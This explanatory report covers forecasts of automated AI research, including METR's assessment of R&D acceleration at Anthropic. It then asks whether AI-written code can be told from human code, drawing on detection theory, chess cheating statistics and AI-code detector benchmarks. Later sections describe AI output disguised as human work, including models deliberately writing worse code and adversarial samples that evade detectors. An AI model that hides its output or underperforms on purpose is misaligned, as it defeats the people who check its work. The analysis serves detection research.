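The April revision had four main causes: METR had released a new version of its task set, newly tested models had continued the fast trend, both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. In August, the group added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for Kokotajlo. That is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed.

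The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters are. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Research at an AI company involves a lot of coding, so if they are right, an Automated Coder should arrive by the end of 2027 as well. Their main reason for these forecasts was a METR report published five days earlier.

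### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

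The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would make the speed-up look larger.

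Unreleased models make a big difference to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. The scores of newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.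 AI was mostly helping researchers do more. One researcher told METR that some experiments hadn't seemed worth a day or two of programming before AI, and that researchers now try far more ideas.

Readers can't check much of this. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible for data on how to train better models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points to a case in which outsiders got a weaker message than the data supported. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 was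 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than making researchers twice as productive, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

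1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to make up the whole difference. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. To double the total, the contribution from methods has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
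2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, output grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough total is ten times.

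Anthropic staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they answered with emoji reactions in a chat channel, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, roughly the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They had pushed their dates back in December 2025 because they assumed that AI would provide only small speedups before full automation, and that assumption now looked wrong.

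A forecast that surprised its makers this badly could also be a reason to doubt the new evidence. Suppose METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if AI really had sped progress up by 1.7 times, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who started at 4% should then end up at only 20%:

0.04 × 0.6 ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2

The AI Futures Project decided to distrust its model instead. That is defensible, because the 4% came from the model and did not account for the chance that the model was wrong. The project has since identified possible errors but has not reached a firm conclusion.

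The group's new dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher come from several calculations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the growth in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Keeping only the runs of the old model that match METR's 1.7 gives February 2027, though the date moves later if the runs also have to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May. Nearly all of these results depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so one misleading dataset from one company could shift most of the dates at once.

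### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent history supports taking early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including the author's own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public did worst, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

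In 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. That forecast was well above the average for every group on the LEAP forecasting panel, yet AI reached 53% a year before the deadline. Most forecasters also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Because the survey's median appears to have been off by about 28 years, the same community's dates for high-level machine intelligence deserve little weight as they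 stand.

AI 2027 turned out to be among the most accurate forecasts, though many readers had dismissed it as extreme. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

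Todd's results show that forecasters underestimated AI progress most on tests with answers that a program or a mathematician can check. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. An Automated Coder is somewhere in between. Much of coding is easy to check, but a company that replaces its engineers also loses their knowledge of what to build and which risks matter. The underestimates of benchmark scores are a good reason to move a forecast of coding skill earlier, but a weaker reason to move a forecast about replacing a whole department.

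### Objections to the forecasts

Critics of extrapolation object that capability has no natural scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps in METR's horizon did not represent equal steps in difficulty, and a straight line on a chart may result from the choice of tasks. Lifland and colleagues had conceded much of this by August, when they wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Uplift avoids the problem because "twenty times faster" has a meaning outside the test. But nobody has measured uplift well at the companies that matter, so estimates of it are mostly guesswork, whereas the horizon is a precise number.

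Performance on tasks with checkable answers may not tell us much about the rest of a programmer's job. METR limits its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks. Defenders of early dates can argue that exponential growth soon makes up for a constant shortfall. If agents' horizon on ordinary company work were 27 times shorter than on METR's tasks, as an adjusted version of Naam's comparison suggests, they would reach any given task length about 17 months later, provided both horizons grow at the same rate. If the horizon on company work doubles only every seven months, the delay keeps growing. There is still little evidence on how fast agents are improving at messy work.

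Bottlenecks could slow progress even if the trends have held so far. Cotra's square-root rule already includes one, because if computing power for experiments stayed fixed, a hundredfold increase in research labour would speed up the search for better methods only tenfold. The limit could be stricter. If testing every idea takes a large training run, more labour eventually adds nothing. In August, Lifland also mentioned a shortage of training data, and Halstead suggested that unreliable judgment or poor alignment might hold back coding agents that were otherwise skilled enough. METR reported no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, but the details are redacted. The bottleneck objection is weaker for an Automated Coder than for the later milestones. The straight-line calculation reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 without further acceleration, so a bottleneck would have to slow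 progress below its current pace to rule out an Automated Coder by then.

People could also choose to slow down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, which is different from what its members expect or want. In the same post in which they predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, they called for a pause or a much slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry in September to improve AI more slowly. Delaying only the release of models would not be enough to move the dates of the first three milestones in the table, because a company could reach them with a model it uses only internally.

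## Whether better work is harder to tell from human work

If the early forecasts are right, by the end of 2027 a leading AI company would rather lose its engineers than its AI coders. That would strongly support the argument's first premise, that AI will write better code than people. But people might still be able to recognise the AI's code, and its higher quality can make it easier to recognise.

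### What "indistinguishable" means

AI code is indistinguishable from human code if a judge can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Anyone who claims this has to specify the judge, the evidence, and which humans they mean.

It matters which humans the AI is compared with. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on the fifteenth version of a paragraph and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different texts. Code varies too, so an AI's patch might be easy to tell from a beginner's but impossible to tell from a senior engineer's. The claim also has to specify the AI, since a model's output changes with its version and instructions.

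A judge who has only a finished file has less evidence than one who can question the person who sent it. Schnell contrasts AI detectors with the interrogator in Turing's imitation game, who could choose each question based on the previous answer. A maintainer who asks a contributor why a patch converts times twice may learn something that isn't in the code.

In its weakest form, the claim is that a person can't tell AI work from human work. Software might still be able to, because a program can find patterns that no reader would notice, such as a slight excess of one kind of loop across a thousand files.

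A stronger claim is that no practical program can tell a model's work from human work. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved a result of this kind for the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. They consider programs of limited size that are given the start of a document and the next *k* tokens, and must classify those tokens as coming from the training data or from the model. A program that succeeds has found continuations that the model produces too often. Making those less probable would bring the model closer to the data and reduce its prediction error. So once a slightly larger model can no longer reduce the error by much, no program of that size can tell the difference.

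The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than most current language models use, and assumes that training finds the best network of a given size. It guarantees only that the model comes to resemble its *training data*, which for code includes many people's bugs and abandoned experiments. A perfect imitation of that data would contain as many bugs, so it couldn't be better. The guarantee no longer holds once reinforcement learning rewards the model for passing tests, which can move it away from the data.

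The strongest claim is that no possible test can tell AI work from human work, however much computing power it uses. This is true only if both sources produce every possible output with exactly the same probability, which is a much stricter condition than the claim about practical programs requires. For example, a watermark can use a secret key to choose between equally good words, leaving a pattern that a program with the key can easily detect but that is practically undetectable by any other program.

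### The best possible detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two sources are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same output. Suppose there are only four ways to write a certain small function, and people and an AI choose among them as follows:

| Version | People | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
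| C | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| D | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

TV is half the sum of the differences, here half of 0.4, or 0.2. It is also the largest gap that any yes-or-no test can produce between the two sources. For example, the test "is it version C or D?" gives a yes for 50% of the AI's functions and 30% of people's, a gap of 20 points.

The best strategy for a judge is to name whichever source is more likely to have produced the version in question, which means "human" for A and B and "AI" for C and D. This is right for 70% of the human functions and 50% of the AI ones. With equal numbers of each, the judge is right 60% of the time, in line with the general formula:

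best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

As Schnell explains, the remaining errors come from the overlap between the sources. People write version C too, and when they do, the judge gets it wrong. A better detector can't avoid these errors, because nothing in the function reveals who wrote it. By the same formula, if a detector is right 60% of the time in the long run, TV is at least 0.2.

Most detectors give each item a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which an item counts as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI work but flags more human work. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every threshold, the share of AI work caught against the false positive rate, which is the share of human work wrongly flagged. The area under the curve is the chance that a random AI item scores higher than a random human one, with ties counting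 as half. A detector with an area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one with an area of 1 separates the two perfectly.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on that area:

area ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

It follows from the fact that the share of AI work caught can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. The highest curve this allows starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1 and then stays flat, and the formula gives the area underneath. For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.68. Even the best possible detector may not reach it, and for the four versions in the table the best area is 0.61. The same fact also means that if TV is 0.2 and a school or company accepts a false positive rate of only 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of the AI work.

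### What more samples change

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a judge often has more than one item. Their example is a judge who can read many posts from a Twitter account that may belong to a person or a bot. If the two sources differ at all, the total variation (TV) distance between collections of independent items approaches 1 as the collections grow.

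Take 200 independent functions that all come from one source, and count how many are version C or D. The expected share is 50% for the AI and 30% for people, so the judge answers "AI" if the share is above 40%. To cause a mistake, the share has to be at least 10 points away from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray, gives:

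chance of error ≤ exp(−2 × 200 × 0.1²) = exp(−4) ≈ 1.8%

A test that is right 60% of the time on one function is therefore right at least 98% of the time on 200. If the gap were 2 points instead of 20, the same guarantee would require 20,000 functions, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

The two results are compatible because one limits what a judge can learn from a single item and the other concerns large collections. A maintainer reviewing one small pull request from a stranger is close to the first case, while an employer with a year of someone's code is closer to the second. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about whether AI text is detectable. They probably disagree partly because they assume different amounts of evidence.

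The 1.8% also depends on the functions being independent, and functions from one project rarely are. Programmers copy their own earlier work, and a whole file may follow one template. Suppose the 200 functions are in ten files, and every function in a file follows the same pattern. The judge then has only ten independent items, and Hoeffding's limit on the chance of error rises from 1.8% to 82%, which guarantees almost nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent items by dividing them into groups that are independent of each other, as summarised in the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). Dependence therefore increases the amount of code a judge needs, but doesn't make detection impossible.

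Mixed authorship causes a different problem. If a programmer has AI write half of the functions, about 40% will be version C or D. That share is at the threshold, so the verdict is close to random.

The test can also be badly unfair to individuals. If a programmer happens to write version C or D half the time, as the AI does, the test will misclassify them as an AI at least 98% of the time, and collecting more of their code will only make that error more certain. A large sample can show that someone doesn't write like the average person, but a judge also has to know how that person normally writes to show that they didn't write the code.

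### Whether newer models write more like people

Sadasivan and colleagues' limit makes detection hard only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is small. They assume that TV will shrink as models advance, and offer two experiments in support. In the first, larger neural networks imitated artificial three-token sequences more closely. The second compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found that the larger ones were closer to the kind of web text they had learned from. To make this estimate manageable, the team sorted all tokens into about five equal groups and compared only the sequences of groups.

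But GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, so a better GPT-2 is by definition a better imitator of human writing. Today's models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable while making its text less like a person's, as happened with DeepSeek's early reasoning model.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, tested the assumption more directly, though with prose instead of code. They took 1,000 human texts and had 15 models from three generations write on matching prompts, usually at a length of 150 to 300 words. Every model then judged whether each text was human or AI-made. Average accuracy was as follows:

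| Texts written by | Judged by 2024–25 models | Judged by 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 models | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| 2024–25 models | 61.9% | 95.1% |
| 2026 models | 57.7% | 91.5% |

The newest models' texts were a little harder to recognise, as the argument predicts, but improvements in the judges made far more difference. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 99.2% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.7's texts were the hardest for the judges as a whole, but Gemini was still right on 98.9% of that part of the test. The reversed formula then gives a TV of about 0.98 between Claude's texts and the human ones, which is far from zero.

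That figure applies only to these 1,000 human texts, which come from a public collection, so some judges may have been trained on them. The models also weren't prompted to disguise their writing.

A detector can fail on a new model for reasons unrelated to how human the model sounds. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), detectors trained on essays by earlier GPT models generally struggled with essays by GPT-5, but a detector trained on essays from all the models recognised each model's work very well. The older detectors struggled because GPT-5 had a new style that wasn't in their training data.

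Quality can also improve while style stays the same. If an AI always called a function's output `result` and people always called it `total`, TV would be 1 no matter how good the code was.

Maintainers discourage such habits to some extent, because they want code that follows their project's conventions. An AI that improves by their standard therefore also writes more like the project's human contributors. But conventions leave many choices open, and a model can make those choices in its own way.

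### When quality gives the author away

Quality can be evidence of authorship. Suppose AI patches pass a certain review 90% of the time and human patches pass 70% of the time. Because review is a yes-or-no test, this 20-point gap means the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human patches is at least 0.2. If half the patches came from AI, a judge who saw only the review results could answer "AI" for every accepted patch and "human" for every rejected one, and be right 60% of the time.

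If an AI's work is measurably better than that of a group of people, anyone who can measure the same quality can tell its work from theirs. An AI could still surpass people and produce work that looks like theirs if the judge can't see the difference in quality, perhaps because it shows up only after years of maintenance. It could also surpass one group while being indistinguishable from another. For example, an AI may be better than the median professional and write code that looks just like a top specialist's.

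The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final is an extreme example. OpenAI's system solved problem C, and none of the 12 human finalists did. A judge who received a correct solution, and knew it came from one of the 13 entrants during the contest, could have been certain that the AI wrote it. Schnell shows that such certainty always requires an output that the humans in question could not have produced. In ordinary programming, it is very hard to establish that no person could have written a piece of code.

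Chess has had this problem for longer, because engines (chess-playing programs) overtook the best human players about two decades ago. Cheats get moves from an engine, and investigators look for people who play too much like one. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) has approved one statistical method, developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, outlines the model behind it, which works roughly as follows:

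1. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each position.
2. The model uses the player's rating, a measure of strength based on past results, to estimate how likely such a player is to choose each move.
3. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the number of times the player should match the engine.
4. The model compares this with the actual number and expresses the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the expected value.

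Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the formula for the z-score, where *r* is the probability of a match in each position:

z = (actual matches − sum of r) / √(sum of r(1 − r))

If a player has a 50% chance of matching the engine in each of 100 positions, the expected number of matches is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. A player with 70 matches has a z-score of 4, and a score that high occurs by chance about one time in 31,574. Regan then lowers the score by 10% to 15%, because moves in the same game are not fully independent.

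Undisguised engine play in chess is very easy to spot. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, expects a player rated 1400 to match the engine's first choice 39% of the time, and a player rated 2800, about the level of the world's best, to match it only 61% of the time. If every position were equally hard, even a player rated 2800 who copied the engine's first choice in 100 positions would have a z-score of about 8.

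### What the chess method can and cannot prove

A z-score of 4 corresponds to odds of 31,573 to 1 against chance, which Regan adjusts for the rarity of cheating to get the odds of guilt. He estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheats in person, and between one in 50 and one in 100 online. Using the rarer figures, he divides odds of roughly 30,000 to 1 by 10,000 for an in-person game, leaving 3 to 1, and by 100 for an online game, leaving 300 to 1, so the same score can be convincing online but inadequate in person. He also allows for the number of players tested, since a large enough field is bound to produce an unusual score.

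FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) therefore set different thresholds. FIDE presumes cheating above a z-score of 5.00 in person or 4.25 online, and the player must then rebut the presumption. A score of 2.50 can support other evidence, such as a hidden phone. The FIDE Ethics Commission called statistical evidence "of decisive significance" in two cases from 2015 and 2016, the first in which it considered such evidence. According to Time, the grandmaster Igors Rausis confessed in 2019 when confronted with Regan's data.

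A high match rate proves little without an analysis of the positions. In one game, the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, who was at the centre of a cheating dispute in 2022, matched the engine on 71% of his moves, about ten points more than a player of Magnus Carlsen's class usually does. But the best moves in that game were easy to find, and Regan's model predicted a 69% match rate, The Spectrum reports. Similarly, in the earlier case that made Regan's name, the number of matches was quite normal once he left out the forced moves, according to ChessBase.

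The method also relies on up-to-date ratings. During the pandemic, young players improved while their official ratings stood still, so Regan had to estimate their real strength. A player can also evade the z-score, because it depends on how many moves match the engine's and ignores their order. Turk and Polson show that someone who consults an engine in the hardest positions and plays slightly worse elsewhere can leave the score unchanged. Their test checks whether a player's moves improve just after the position gets difficult. In simulations, it caught 98% of players who relied heavily on an engine, typically after 14 games, but almost none who used one sparingly, even over 60 games.

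FIDE also penalises accusations without adequate evidence. In July 2026, FIDE announced a two-year ban, with one year suspended, for the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik over his public statements about other players. Its ethics commission could not assess the method behind his suspicions because he had not fully disclosed it.

Only part of this approach would work for code. Programmers have no official ratings, and there is rarely one best program to compare theirs with. A maintainer can still compare a patch with the contributor's earlier work, but a beginner who suddenly submits an expert's solution may have learned a lot or had help from a colleague. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing above their rating, and maintainers would do well to be equally careful.

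### When everyone writes the same code

Programming has its own forced moves. A calendar program needs to know which years are leap years, and a Python programmer might write:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Python's calendar module contains the same test. An expert, an AI and a student who has looked up the rule could easily all write it character for character. If they always do, TV is zero for this task, and 200 such functions give no more evidence of who wrote them than one does. Even a weak model can be indistinguishable from an expert on this task, and a stronger model can't improve on that.

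Longer programs usually leave more room for choice. Schnell notes that extra text never hurts the best possible detector but may not help it. If the specification sets the names and the order of the steps, and an automatic formatter sets the layout, a hundred more lines may reveal almost nothing about who wrote them.

### Imitation on request

An AI that is better than people can also imitate less skilled work. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes the Maia project, which trains chess engines to predict the moves of people at various skill levels. Such an engine can play a club player's moves, including the bad ones. A user can also tell a language model to write code like a second-year student, with short comments and a clumsy loop. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to mimic a specific person or group.

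A more capable model can more easily disguise its work as a person's, because it can follow more detailed instructions and probably knows more about how different people program. But it will do so only if someone asks or trains it to.

An AI can imitate someone's naming style, comments and layout without making its code worse, but to imitate their ability it has to submit worse code than it could write. Someone who wants strong code that looks human can compromise by writing most of the program themselves and leaving only the hardest function to the AI. Careful chess cheats similarly get help with only a few moves, which can have a disproportionate effect on the result if the help is well timed.

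Imitation is also useful for detection. Investigators can train a model to predict what a particular player would do, then look for games that depart from its predictions. An imperfect imitation differs from what it imitates, and even a small difference can be detectable with enough samples.

### Which premises survive

How well the argument works depends on how good the AI is.

The third premise is partly right, because if AI writes worse code than people, its faults help a judge recognise it. But Improta and colleagues' comparison showed that faults are not the only clue. When code is tightly specified, there may be no clues.

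Suppose instead that AI code passes review exactly as often as human code. Review results then no longer help the judge tell the two apart. The fourth premise, that better AI will lose its faults, may well be true, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because two sources can write equally good code and choose different names for everything in it.

If the first premise is true and AI writes better code than people, that counts against the conclusion that its code can't be told from theirs, at least for the people it has surpassed and for a judge who can measure the difference. The second premise, that AI works without human help, also counts against the conclusion, because code that comes entirely from one model is easier to identify from a large sample than code that a person has partly written or revised.

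The third premise is therefore false as stated, and the fourth is not enough to support the conclusion even if true. A sound argument would instead need to assume that the AI can closely imitate the people in question, that somebody has told it to, and that the judge has too little evidence to notice what the imitation misses. All three could easily be true of a single pull request from a stranger, but they are much less likely to hold for a year's work from an AI that nobody has asked to hide.

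## Detecting AI-written code

An AI-code detector is a program that estimates whether AI produced a finished piece of code. With enough code from one author, it is possible in principle to distinguish any two sources that differ, but detectors rarely have that much, and most existing ones analyze a single function or file. Several are right more than 90% of the time on code that resembles their training examples, but some do worse than random guessing on unfamiliar code.

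### How detectors work

These two functions, invented for illustration, both compute an average:

```python
def calculate_average(numbers):
    """Return the average of a list of numbers."""
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

```python
def avg(xs):
    return sum(xs)/len(xs)
```

Many readers would guess that AI wrote the longer one. Stylometry is a way to make such judgments by measuring an author's habits. A stylometric detector records features such as the average length of names, the number of `if` statements, the share of blank lines and how deeply the code is nested, then looks for combinations that are more common in AI code. In *LLMSniffer*, Dihan and Muhtasim (2026) compare their system with one that uses 140 such features, all chosen by hand.

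A trained classifier finds its own features in labelled examples. Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli, in *Is This You, LLM?*, built one in 2025 that covers ten programming languages:

1. They collected human solutions from Rosetta Code, a website where people solve the same tasks in many languages.
2. An open model, StarCoder2, translated solutions from one language to another. A person's Python program became an AI-written Java program for the same task.
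3. They picked equal numbers of human and AI programs, with at most one of each per task in any language. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to recognise tasks instead of authors.
4. They deleted blank space at the start and end of every program, because StarCoder2 left a recognisable pattern there.
5. They trained a neural network on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest. For each program, it outputs a probability that AI was the author.

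Other detectors need no labelled examples. They run the code through a language model and record the probability the model assigns to each token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average of their natural logarithms is about −0.34. If the last token is instead an odd variable name with a probability of 0.05, the average drops to −1.11. AI code tends to have a higher average, because models mostly generate tokens to which they and similar models assign a high probability.

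Very ordinary human code also scores high, so some detectors make small random changes to the code and compare its scores before and after, as Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*. The score of AI code usually drops more than that of human code, since most changes replace a probable choice with a less probable one. DetectCodeGPT, which is designed for code, changes only the layout by inserting spaces and line breaks.

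A related method has a language model rewrite the program and measures how much the code changes. Code that already resembles what the model would write should change little. The simplest method is to show a language model the code and ask who wrote it.

### Why code gives less away than prose

The next token is forced more often in code than in prose. In a function that computes an average, `len(xs)` almost has to follow `sum(xs)/`, while a sentence in an email could continue in dozens of ways. Djire (2026) notes in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* that syntax rules shrink the differences in token probabilities that text detectors depend on. If nine of every ten tokens are forced, averaging over all ten reduces a difference in the remaining one to a tenth of its size.

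Names, layout and comments can vary more freely. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) found in *AICD Bench* that naming patterns were central to telling human and AI code apart. But names, layout and comments are all easy to change, which is a problem for detection.

Dihan and Muhtasim removed comments from the programs before training their classifier, so that it had to learn from the code. It was right 78% of the time on code from a different source than its training examples, compared with 70% for an earlier detector. On contest solutions, where the AI programs came from GPT-4, it reached 94.65%, up from 91%. Removing comments may not explain these gains, because the version they tested with comments also had a simpler final stage.

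### Why good scores don't carry over

Gurioli and colleagues' classifier for detecting AI-written code was 84.1% accurate on average, ranging from 79.3% for Python and JavaScript to 89.4% for Go. Its accuracy fell to 72.8% on a separate set of Python programs, in which ChatGPT rather than StarCoder2 wrote the AI code.

Classifiers trained on a single language did better on that language but could fail badly on another. One was right on 98.4% of C++ programs but only 24.1% of Kotlin programs. Reversing all its Kotlin classifications would have made it right 75.9% of the time, so it had evidently learned a real difference between human and AI code, but one that was reversed in Kotlin.

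AICD Bench tests this weakness with two million pieces of code in nine languages, written by people and 77 AI models. Its three tasks are to decide whether a person or AI wrote the code, to name the family of models it came from, and to sort code into human, AI, hybrid and "adversarial", meaning AI code produced to look human.

Orel and colleagues score detectors by macro F1. F1 for AI code combines precision, the share of flagged samples that AI wrote, with recall, the share of AI-written samples that the detector flags. Macro F1 averages this with the same measure for human code. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 when AI and human samples are equally common.

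For the human-or-AI task, the detectors trained on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++. Their average scores were as follows:

| Test code | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Same languages, same kind of program | 0.63 |
| New languages, same kind of program | 0.42 |
| Same languages, new kinds of program | 0.20 |
| New languages, new kinds of program | 0.21 |

New kinds of program, namely research code and general-purpose software, reduced the detectors' performance far more than new programming languages did. Many detectors had come to rely on the standard opening lines of contest solutions. Explanatory text, which is common in research code, often led them to label human-written code as AI-generated.

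On the full test, random labels would have scored 0.46, higher than any of the trained detectors. Six of the detectors scored exactly 0.18, the score a detector would get on this test by giving every file the rarer label. That label was probably "AI", since Orel and colleagues found human files that every detector labeled AI, but no AI files that every detector labeled human. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model with no special training for the task, did better, scoring 0.62 on a 5% sample of the test when instructed to reason step by step.

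Identifying the model family that wrote the code was harder still, and the best detector scored 0.33. It labelled 99.6% of human code as human, but also 47.6% of the StarCoder family's code. Several StarCoder models were trained only to predict the next token of public code, so this fits the theory that a model trained purely to imitate produces output close to its training data.

A bias towards the most common answer could also produce such errors. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) trained a classifier on a similar task in which 88.4% of the code was human-written. It reached 88.4% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.086, about the scores it would get by always answering "human".

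*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes an entry in a contest run by SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing. The contest used data closely related to AICD Bench. The paper reports that about 457,000 of the 500,000 training samples for the human-or-AI task were in Python. The test set added five languages, along with research and production code.

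Some entrants coped with the change much better than others. Chauhan and Nur's system for this task scored 0.993 on familiar code and 0.845 on the test set. They had hidden specific words and dropped random tokens during training so that the classifier couldn't depend on patterns specific to one model. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, scored 0.789 with a language model trained only lightly, to keep it from fitting the training code too closely. The organisers' baseline scored 0.305.

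The detectors' usual mistake was to flag human code as AI-written. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that was almost perfect on its training data. On the test set it caught 88% of AI code, but 78% of the code it flagged was human. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) report a similar problem, which they partly solved by flagging code only when their model rated it as certain to be AI-written. That raised their score from 0.48 to 0.70, which put them tenth out of 81.

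### Code that people and AI write together

Most of these tests assume that each file has a single author, but programmers often use AI to change part of a file that a person wrote. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) presents a benchmark of such files, built from 4,196 Python files in a collection released in 2019, before AI coding tools were common. A language model selected passages, replaced each with a comment describing what the code did, and then wrote new code from the comments. Doing this with three models produced 10,488 versions, in which 17% of the lines were labeled as AI-written. Lines that the model reproduced exactly were still labeled as human.

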